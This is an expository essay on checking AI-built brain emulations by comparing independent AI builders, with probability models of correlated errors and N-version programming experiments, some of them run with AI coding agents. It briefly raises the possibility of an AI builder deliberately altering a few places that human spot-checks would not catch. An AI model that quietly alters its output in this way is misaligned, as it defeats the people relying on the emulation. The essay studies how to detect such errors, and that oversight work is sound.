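# Independent reconstruction and cross-checking of AI-built brain emulations

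## What is to be checked, and why one builder may not be enough

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would preserve the brain, image it finely enough to see where its cells connect, work out the wiring from the images, and run the result as a program. An *emulation* is a running model meant to reproduce a particular brain's causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Software already does much of the work on insect brains, and if human brains are ever emulated, AI systems will probably build the emulations. The people who receive them may have no good way to tell whether they are correct.

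One proposed safeguard is to have several separately developed AI systems build emulations from the same images, let outsiders examine the data, and compare the finished emulations. The idea is appealing because people who cannot check an expert usually ask a second one. Whether it works for brains depends on what kinds of mistakes can occur and whether different systems would make the same ones.

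### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the target system from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. The model is an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of the difference is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far too little information to determine how the writer's brain works. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

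A long and convincing conversation with a supposed brain emulation is weak evidence that it is a real one, because a good imitation of the person would be convincing too. A capable AI system with access to the person's letters and recordings could produce a very good imitation.

In September 2026, after the release of a new fly *connectome* (a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses, or contact points, between them), videos spread online of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One programmer had overtrained the fly on a single music track, so that it barely used its visual input. Others had put a flexible trained controller on top of the wiring. In these cases, the simulated fly brain contributed little to the behaviour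 shown in the videos.

A similar caution applies to "digital twins". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes scientists' plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it. Such a model could predict the recorded data very well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### From brain to emulation, and what can go wrong on the way

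To preserve the brain, technicians first perfuse it with chemicals that fix its structure. They then remove it and cut it up for imaging, which destroys it. Any tissue that tears or falls away at this stage is missing for everyone who works on the brain afterwards.

Scanning turns the tissue into images. Most existing maps come from electron microscope images of sections a few tens of nanometres thick. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers generally want 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The *scan* is the raw image data from one brain, before any interpretation. Some sections go missing or are spoiled, and Zanichelli and colleagues name such defects as a primary cause of the tracing errors that people must later correct by hand. However carefully it is done, electron microscopy captures shape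 but very little about molecules, such as which neurotransmitter a cell releases or which receptors sit at a synapse.

Next, software has to line up each image with its neighbours. Misalignment is one of the main causes of errors in automated tracing, though recent methods have cut it to as little as 0.06 per cent of image pairs. Even at that rate, an axon one millimetre long, which passes through some 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing, would cross about thirty misaligned pairs, though some of these would be harmless.

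*Segmentation* is the automatic division of the scan into separate cells. A neural network learns to do this from a *training volume*, a block of tissue in which experts have labelled which voxels belong to which cell, and then segments the rest of the scan. Its two characteristic mistakes are *split errors*, which cut one neuron into pieces, and *merge errors*, which join two neurons into one.

Suppose neuron A has an axon with ten synapses along it, and the axon narrows after the fourth. If the software stops tracing the axon there, the map will show neuron A with four outputs and a separate fragment, attached to no cell body, with six. A simulation built from this map would lack the signals that A should send through those six synapses. Now suppose the software follows A correctly but fuses its axon with the axon of neuron D, which has eight synapses, where the two touch. The map will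 then show one cell with eighteen outputs, and in a simulation, whatever excites D would also send false signals to A's targets.

Other software finds the synapses and identifies which cell is sending and which is receiving. It can miss a real synapse, mark one that isn't there, or assign a real one to the wrong neighbouring cell. In the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, software detected 523 million synapses, too many for people to check individually.

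People still take part in *proofreading*, which means finding and correcting errors in a segmentation. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Mineault puts the proofreading for the first complete fly brain map at 33 person-years. Proofreaders can miss an error or change something that was right. Software is taking over this step too. Google's PATHFINDER generates many candidate ways of assembling fragments into neurons and uses a second network to score how plausible each one looks, which raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Such a scorer might mistake a real neuron with an odd shape for an error and miss an error that has an ordinary shape.

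A wiring diagram is not enough to run an emulation, because a count of synapses leaves out how strong each one is, how long it delays a signal, and how readily each neuron fires. The builder has to infer these properties from images, take them from the literature, or tune them until the model matches recordings of living tissue. Together with the neurons and connections, they make up the *reconstruction*. Errors in these properties are unusually hard to identify, because quite different sets of values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often cannot show which set is right, and that experimenters need to stimulate or silence particular cells and observe the effects.

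The last step is simulation, in which a program computes how the whole network changes over time. The choice of equations is a source of error. The simplest common spiking neuron model has one changing quantity per cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which represent the flow of ions through channels in the membrane, have four or more and require many times as much computation. If the equations omit plasticity, the changes in wiring that come with learning, the emulation may react sensibly for a while but never form a memory.

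### Where things stand in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Simple models based on the fly maps already run, but Mineault says plainly that no one has uploaded a fly.

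Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. The mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that models cover only certain regions, such as 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex. It estimated that human emulation is a few decades away. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons, the number in a human brain. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual connections.

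Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many individuals to get enough. The redundancy proposal concerns the harder case of one brain and one scan, where a builder can be wrong about what the original was like. Any conclusion about that case has to be extrapolated from flies, small blocks of mammal cortex and other branches of engineering.

### Why people cannot simply check the result

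The *builder* is the AI system that turns a scan into an emulation, together with its training data and methods. For the male fly, Google Research used software to segment the images, and experts at Cambridge and at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, proofread and labelled the neurons. This arrangement works as long as a trained person can look at one spot in the images and judge reasonably well whether two fragments belong to the same cell.

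Scale is one reason people could not check all of a builder's work by hand. The female fly's connectome was built from 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and a fly brain is smaller than a poppy seed. If each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain took the 40 hours that a difficult mouse neuron takes, proofreading would need about 1.7 billion working years. Many human neurons are smaller and simpler than that, but a hundredth of the figure is still 17 million years. Checkers could instead sample a few thousand random places, which would give a decent estimate of how often a builder errs. The sample would reveal much less about rare errors that matter a great deal, and almost nothing about whether a builder had altered a handful of places it had reason to change.

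The other problem is that human checkers may be less capable than the builder, which more computing power or staff does not fix. If a builder that reads tissue better than any person joins two fragments that look separate to an expert, the expert cannot tell whether the builder is right or has made a mistake. Asking the builder for its reasons may help, but a persuasive explanation is not evidence about the tissue, and the builder may have relied on patterns across thousands of images that no one can hold in mind. Inferred cell properties are even harder to check. For example, there may be no place in the scan where a person could see that the value given for a synapse's strength is wrong.

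### The redundancy proposal

The proposal is to check builders against each other, because no human can judge the whole result. Separate teams would develop two or more builders and give each the same scan, without letting any builder see another's work. The scan and the intermediate results would be open, so that outsiders could inspect disputed places or run a builder of their own. There is some precedent for this openness in work on small brains. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* offers the male fly's images for download as well as the finished map. Finally, someone would compare the outputs, from the wiring up to the behaviour of the running emulations, and investigate every mismatch. Checking everything is impossible, but checking only where the builders differ may be manageable.

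Cross-checking catches errors only to the extent that builders fail differently. Failures are *independent* when one builder's error at a place does not change the probability that another builder erred there. A *common-mode failure* affects several builders through a shared cause. Builders can share four things, each of which can cause a different kind of common-mode failure.

The builders all work from the same scan by design. If a section is missing where an axon crosses crowded tissue, all of them may connect the axon to the same wrong fibre.

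Different builders may share training data. If the experts who labelled a training volume consistently misread some thin structure, every builder trained on that volume will tend to misread it too. Builders can also share data indirectly, because proofread maps are used to train later software. A builder trained on the corrected output of an older one can repeat errors that the proofreaders missed.

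Two builders may share a method even when their work looks unrelated. A recent technique called LICONN swells brain tissue in a gel and images it with light microscopes, a very different process from electron microscopy. But its developers traced the cells with flood-filling networks, a segmentation method already used in electron microscopy, and adopted the manual proofreading that follows it. Builders who use different kinds of images could therefore still make the same kinds of errors.

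Builders may also share a specification, meaning the decision about what must be copied. Errors in the specification are easy to overlook because nothing malfunctions. Gap junctions, for instance, are direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopy alone usually fails to reveal. If every builder is instructed to copy only neurons and chemical synapses, they will all follow their instructions correctly and leave gap junctions out, and their reconstructions will match. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved, so nobody can yet write a specification with confidence.

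Agreement between builders therefore does not guarantee that they are correct. If two builders trace the same axon to different cells, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing anything about the brain. But both may be right or both may have made the same merge error if they trace it to the same cell, and comparing their results cannot show which. Disagreements about cell properties are harder to interpret, because two emulations with different synaptic strengths may produce the same activity in every test so far and differ only under a stimulus or drug that no one has tried. How strongly a match suggests that both builders are right depends on how often builders make errors and how often, when one makes an error, the other makes the same one in the same place.

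## How much agreement between builders is worth: the probability theory

A reconstruction involves many separate decisions, such as whether an axon entering one side of a damaged patch of tissue is the same as one leaving the other side. We call each decision a place. If each builder is wrong at a fraction p of places, and two builders fail independently, both are wrong at p² of them. With p = 0.001, that is one place in a million. Comparing two builders' work would leave a thousandth of the errors that one builder makes, and adding a third builder would cut the remainder by another factor of a thousand.

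The same argument explains why engineers fit two pumps instead of one. It works for parts that wear out independently, but much less well for mistakes of design and judgement, which are the kind builders make. Most of the theory of such mistakes comes from software and nuclear engineering. The mathematics also applies to brain reconstruction, but the failure rates measured in those fields do not.

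### Why hard places spoil the calculation

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They asked what proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job would write a program that fails on a particular input. For brain reconstruction, let d(x) be the chance that a builder picked at random from all possible builders makes an error at location x. This chance would be close to zero for a thick fibre in clean tissue, but might be 0.5 where a thin axon crosses a missing section.

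Now pick two builders separately. At any given place x, both err with probability d(x)², because the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over all places, and writing E for an average, gives

P(both wrong) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

The first term on the right is the p² of the simple calculation. The second is the variance of d, which measures how much difficulty varies from place to place. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if d is the same everywhere. So two builders whose developers never communicated will still tend to fail together if some places are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. A low average error rate does not make the failures independent, because independence depends on how evenly the errors are spread.

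Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by noting that when one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a matching model for hardware, due to Hughes, in which the operating conditions vary. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for both. Badly stained tissue could affect builders in the same way. Experiments support the general prediction. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 coincident failures among AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

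Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of places are hard, with d = 0.5, and that d = 0.001 at the rest. One builder then errs at 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 of places, or 0.60 per cent. Two builders err together at 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or 0.25 per cent. This is about 70 times the 0.0036 per cent we would get by treating their errors as independent and squaring 0.60 per cent. Nearly all of the joint errors come from the hard places.

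| Outcome per million yes-or-no places | If failures were independent | With 1 per cent hard places |
|---|---|---|
| One builder wrong | 5,990 | 5,990 |
| Two builders both wrong | 36 | 2,501 |
| Two builders disagree | 11,908 | 6,978 |
| Majority of three wrong | 107 | 5,003 |

A second builder's agreement still lowers the chance that an answer is wrong here, from about 1 in 167 to about 1 in 400. If the builders' errors were independent, it would fall to about 1 in 27,500. If each of the 523 million synapses in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex counted as one place, two builders would agree on a wrong answer at about 1.3 million of them, compared with fewer than 19,000 if their errors were independent.

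The row for disagreements is easy to misread. Builders that find the same places hard disagree less often than independent builders with the same error rate, so a checker who judged quality by the number of mismatches would rate them higher. A checker who saw 6,978 mismatches per million and assumed independence would infer an error rate of 0.35 per cent per builder and about 12 joint errors per million, but the true number of joint errors is about 200 times larger.

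### Adding builders, by vote or by investigation

A third builder allows a majority vote. At an easy place, two or more of the three err about three times in a million. At a hard place, each builder is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. The vote is therefore wrong at 0.50 per cent of all places, only slightly better than one builder's 0.60 per cent. Five builders or a hundred would do no better, because the majority would still be wrong at half of the hard places.

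If d at the hard places is 0.6 instead, one builder errs at 0.70 per cent of places and a vote of three at 0.65 per cent. A vote of seven errs at 0.71 per cent, slightly worse than a single builder, and the rate rises towards the full 1 per cent as more voters are added. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if d never exceeds 0.5, but an average error rate below 0.5 does not guarantee this. Even where voting helps, it may take many more versions than expected. In one of their hypothetical cases, five versions would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed.

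The redundancy proposal, however, is to investigate mismatches, which is a better use of extra builders than voting. If investigators resolve every mismatch correctly, errors remain only where every builder is wrong. In the original example, two builders leave 2,501 errors per million, three leave about 1,250, and ten leave about 10, because each new builder has an even chance of getting a hard place right.

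That steady improvement depends on the hard places having a d of 0.5, which a comparison of two builders could not establish. Suppose instead that every builder is certain to err at the same 0.25 per cent of places and has a 0.35 per cent chance of error at each of the others. One builder is again wrong at 0.60 per cent of places, and two are both wrong at 0.25 per cent. But adding a third builder, or even a hundredth, now removes almost no further errors. The two cases therefore give the same error rates with two builders but very different ones with ten.

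### Builders that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model covers teams that are free to work as they like and differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, d_A and d_B, and the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = E[d_A × d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

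A covariance now replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble in the same places, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If method A tends to do badly where method B does well, and vice versa, two builders, one using each method, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, a builder that follows membranes from one image to the next might do badly where an image is missing. One that judges the shapes of whole neurons might bridge the gap but make mistakes on neurons with odd shapes. Suppose each method has a d of 0.5 at 1 per cent of places and 0.001 everywhere else, and the two methods' hard places don't overlap. Each builder still errs at 0.60 per cent of places, but they err together at only 11 places per million, compared with 36 if their errors were independent and 2,501 when they shared all their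 hard places.

The gain disappears quickly as the sets of hard places overlap. If half of each method's hard places are also hard for the other, joint errors rise to 1,256 per million. To match the joint error rate of independent methods, the two can share only about one hard place in a hundred, which is the overlap expected by chance. Such a small overlap seems unlikely in brain reconstruction, because missing tissue is missing for every method. Even for software, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

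Different methods still help when the covariance is positive, because for builders of equal quality the covariance will usually be smaller than the variance it replaces. But if method B is so much weaker than A that, in the places where A is most likely to err, it errs more often than a second A builder would, a mixed pair is worse than two A builders.

Using a variety of methods can also make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose there are three kinds of hard place, each making up 0.5 per cent of all places, and each of three methods always fails on a different two of the kinds. Every builder then errs at 1 per cent of places. If all three builders used the same method, their majority vote would also err at 1 per cent. With one builder using each method, two of the three are wrong at every hard place, so the vote errs at 1.5 per cent. The third builder dissents at each of these places,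 so investigators who looked into every mismatch could find all the errors, but a plan that settled mismatches by majority vote would discard this information.

### The beta factor

Nobody can list d for every place in a brain, or for every condition a pump might meet. Reliability engineers often use a cruder model with one number for shared failures. In the beta-factor model, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sets it out, a constant fraction β of each component's failures comes from shared causes, and a shared cause always disables every component in the group. The other failures are independent. For two builders,

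P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The probability of joint failure is therefore about 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if all failures were independent, even though nine in ten are. Reducing the independent failures would change this figure almost not at all. Adding a third builder would not help either, because in this model a shared cause always makes every builder fail. The Commission's guide calls that assumption reasonable for groups of up to three or four components and generally too pessimistic for larger ones. Later models add parameters for causes that make only some of the group fail.

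Littlewood cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. With values in that range, if a system needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands, each component can fail only about 5 times in a thousand. If failures were independent, 18 would be acceptable. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. No β has been established for brain builders. In the example with 1 per cent hard places, a second builder is wrong 42 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4.

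Measuring β once and continuing to use it may also be unsafe. Littlewood raises the possibility that the shared fraction grows as components improve, though there is little hard evidence either way. In the example, if developers cut the error rate at easy places tenfold but make no progress at hard ones, each builder's overall error rate falls from 0.60 to 0.51 per cent, joint errors stay at 0.25 per cent, and β rises to about 0.5. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a related trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

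### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between checkers' findings can also give an estimate of how many errors remain. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose two teams separately audit one reconstruction. The first finds 400 errors, the second finds 300, and 240 appear on both lists. The second list serves as a sample of all the errors, and the first team caught 240 of those 300, or 80 per cent. If it caught 80 per cent of all errors, there are 400 / 0.8 = 500 in total. Together the teams found 460 different errors, so an estimated 40 remain undetected. The general formula for the total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. A variant of the method replaces the first audit with deliberately planted errors.

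The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are harder to find than others, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low, for the same reason that builders fail together in hard places. Suppose there are 800 errors, 400 obvious and 400 subtle, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any obvious error and a 10 per cent chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each team finds 400 errors, with 328 in common, and the formula gives a total of 488. The teams would believe they had missed about 16 errors, when they had actually missed 328. Errors that neither team is able to see don't affect the estimate.

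*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several capture-recapture estimates on requirements documents that contained 15 to 29 known defects and were read by software professionals at NASA. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none was satisfactory, and with three, the best was typically 27 per cent too low. Formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did better once there were four or more inspectors, though some of them occasionally gave wild overestimates.

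A brain reconstruction would contain far more than 29 errors, which would make the estimate steadier but not remove the bias. A redundancy scheme with two or three auditing teams would be in the range where the method did worst. The estimate is better treated as a rough minimum for the number of errors.

Checkers also cannot apply the formula directly to two builders' reconstructions, because it requires two lists of confirmed errors. When both builders make the same mistake, their outputs match, so nobody lists it as an error and the overlap m is unknown.

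### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

So far "both wrong" has mostly meant that both builders gave the same wrong answer. That is true of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two fragments belong together, but other questions have several possible wrong answers, so two builders can both be wrong and still disagree. Eckhardt and Lee counted a majority of wrong outputs as a system failure whether or not the outputs matched, because they had in mind critical uses such as flight control and assumed nobody could step in when the versions disagreed. Checkers comparing brain reconstructions have time to investigate a mismatch, so only matching errors stay hidden.

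Suppose an axon enters a gap and five fibres come out on the other side, one of them the right continuation. If two builders both choose wrongly, and their wrong choices fall evenly on the other four fibres, they will pick the same wrong fibre a quarter of the time. If all the hard places were like this, a comparison would miss only about 625 of the 2,501 joint errors per million. But wrong choices are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because one of the wrong fibres may have the same thickness and direction as the axon that went in, and every builder will then tend to choose it.

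Researchers who study language models separately measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this rate is higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. These were multiple-choice questions in text, and the rate for brain images could be quite different. That rate matters a good deal for the proposal because the rate of hidden errors is the joint error rate multiplied by the matching rate.

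### What the models need from data

The difficulty models describe averages over all the builders that someone might have made, so a particular pair can be much better or worse. Two builders might fail at entirely separate places, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would no more refute their result than two heads in a row would prove a coin biased. For the same reason, Littlewood and colleagues say that the average results cannot support strong claims about any one system, yet the people who receive an emulation depend on the particular builders that produced it.

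Estimating d at a place requires many builders and a known right answer. Littlewood and colleagues thought this impractical for software because hardly anyone could afford dozens of versions of a program. AI has weakened that objection. Ron and colleagues had coding agents generate 69 candidate programs, 48 of which passed an initial test. Developers might train dozens of builders and run them on a small block of tissue, but they would still need the right answers for that block.

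The builders would also have to be independent draws, and shared training data would make them less independent. Suppose half of all labelling teams would misread a certain thin structure, and builders copy their labels. Two builders trained on volumes labelled by different teams are both wrong about that structure a quarter of the time, and they disagree half the time, which gives checkers something to investigate. Two builders trained on the same labelled volume are both wrong half the time and never disagree. An estimate of d based on builders with varied training would not reflect this effect at all.

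The models also assume that each place has a right answer and that someone has decided how much it counts. Eckhardt and Lee weight inputs by how often they occur in use. For an emulation, the weights should reflect how much damage an error at each place would do. Wrongly joining two neurons near their cell bodies probably does more damage than losing the tip of one branch, but nobody has good figures for this. The models do not count omissions from the specification, such as gap junctions, as errors.

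Showing that even a simple error rate is low requires many known answers. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. By the same arithmetic, checkers would need about 128,000 randomly chosen places with known answers, and no joint error at any of them, to show with the same confidence that two builders are both wrong at no more than 36 places per million, the rate predicted in the example if their errors are independent. Choosing these places at random is difficult because the places where experts can be sure of the answer are mostly the easy ones.

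## Experiments with independently written programs, by people and by AI

No one has yet had several AI systems build emulations from the same scan, so the closest evidence on whether separate workers make the same mistakes comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but it has rarely been used outside safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

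Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early uses of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals near Gothenburg turned red on any mismatch. They also report an argument very close to the redundancy proposal. Its supporters said that two programs are unlikely to contain the same fault, so engineers could run both on huge numbers of test inputs and accept the output wherever they agreed, without anyone working out the right answer. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently.

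### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results. Knight and Leveson had already fixed the ambiguities that an earlier project exposed in the specification.

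The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an oracle, a trusted source of right answers. The oracle was a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's.

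The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, with a standard deviation of 11. This actually happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

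In some pairs, the programs' failures overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so by chance the two would have shared about 0.3 failures.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, so the faults that survive testing are more likely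 to be shared. If so, that would be one reason for Littlewood's worry that shared failures make up a larger fraction of all failures as components improve.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They argued that the problem was too small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

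In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. They also said the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided.

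Knight and Leveson analysed the faults in detail with Susan Brilliant and found that many of those that caused coincident failures looked unrelated. Some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Two programs with no mistaken line in common could still fail on the same input, because each computed the wrong function for it. Two brain builders could likewise fail at the same place for what look like different reasons, so inspecting their code or methods for common flaws would not rule out joint errors.

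Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a group of versions gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a flight computer that gives no answer has also failed. When they voted separately on each of the 241 results, they got the same figures, so the choice of definition made no difference in this case.

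The best reply to the critics was a replication by a group led by NASA, which had twenty programs written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics were right that students are not professionals, but the UCLA experiments used students too. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for one problem.

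### Several versions or one good one

Voting worked quite well in the 1986 experiment, despite the shared failures. The published counts imply that a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would fail about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures from about 6,000 per million to about 200.

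Les Hatton argued in 1997 that results like these favour several average versions over one very good one. On the 1986 figures, a single program built with the whole budget would have to be 19 times more reliable to do as well. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues the opposite, citing the computer scientist Lui Sha, who found that, with a finite development budget, one careful version was almost always better. The disagreement depends largely on whether voting still brings a large gain when the individual programs are very good.

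Hatton and Sha both asked how to make a system fail less often. The people who receive an emulation also need to find out how good it is, and a single version, however carefully built, gives them nothing to compare it with. That is a reason to want a second builder even if Sha is right about reliability.

### Nine packages and no right answer

Brain builders will usually have no trusted reference program to check against. Companies that process seismic data, turning recordings of underground echoes into pictures of rock layers, had the same problem. About fifteen large commercial packages did this job using the same or similar published mathematics, and their developers worked separately because they were commercial rivals. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) compared the output of nine packages given the same recordings and settings. The differences between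 the results were not random and grew with the amount of code used, even though the industry had better than average quality standards.

If two packages give values that differ by 2 units, at least one of them is wrong by at least 1. A comparison can therefore set a minimum on the error even when the true value is unknown, but not a maximum, because all nine packages could be wrong in the same direction. Averaging the outputs would not remove an error they all shared. Inferred synaptic strengths would pose the same problem, since their true values cannot be looked up either.

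In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton observes that researchers have spent much more effort counting software defects than measuring how those defects affect a program's output. A count of mismatches between two brain reconstructions likewise does not show how differently the two emulations would behave.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They kept the original specification, the 200-test screening and the million random inputs. The agents came from five systems, used 23 language models and wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed at once and 4 gave wrong answers in the screening, which left 48 programs.

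More than half of these, 27, never failed. The others failed together far more often than expected by chance, mostly because of a geometric problem in two of the fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if two points are 2 units apart and a third is almost midway between them, 0.1 units off the line, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. If the allowed radius is 2, a program with this fault wrongly answers that the points do not fit.

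Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible cause, whereas Knight and Leveson had to consider a shared university curriculum.

Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68 per cent of all possible trios never failed. But much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the average of 387. Two correct programs can always outvote it.

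Voting was much less effective against the shared fault. The published figures are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Assuming they did, we can calculate how many of those 419 errors would remain, on average, if someone picked programs at random and used them in different ways.

| How the programs are used | Errors left, out of 419 |
|---|---|
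| One program | 157 |
| Majority vote of three | 131 |
| Two compared, every mismatch resolved correctly | 57 |
| Three compared, every mismatch resolved correctly | 20 |

The failures were far from independent because more than a third of the programs had the same fault. Voting was still useful because it removed nearly all the other failures. For the shared fault, investigating mismatches would again work much better than voting. But in about one pair in seven, both programs would have the fault. They would give the same 419 wrong answers, so comparing them would not reveal it.

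### Which kinds of variety help

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. A group of programs counted as correct on a problem only if most of its programs passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of those expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%.

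Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language helped a little. Changing the model helped most, though some pairings were much better than others. The best pairing gained 0.59 of the independent benefit with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pair reached 0.97, while one of its models reached 0.98 alone.

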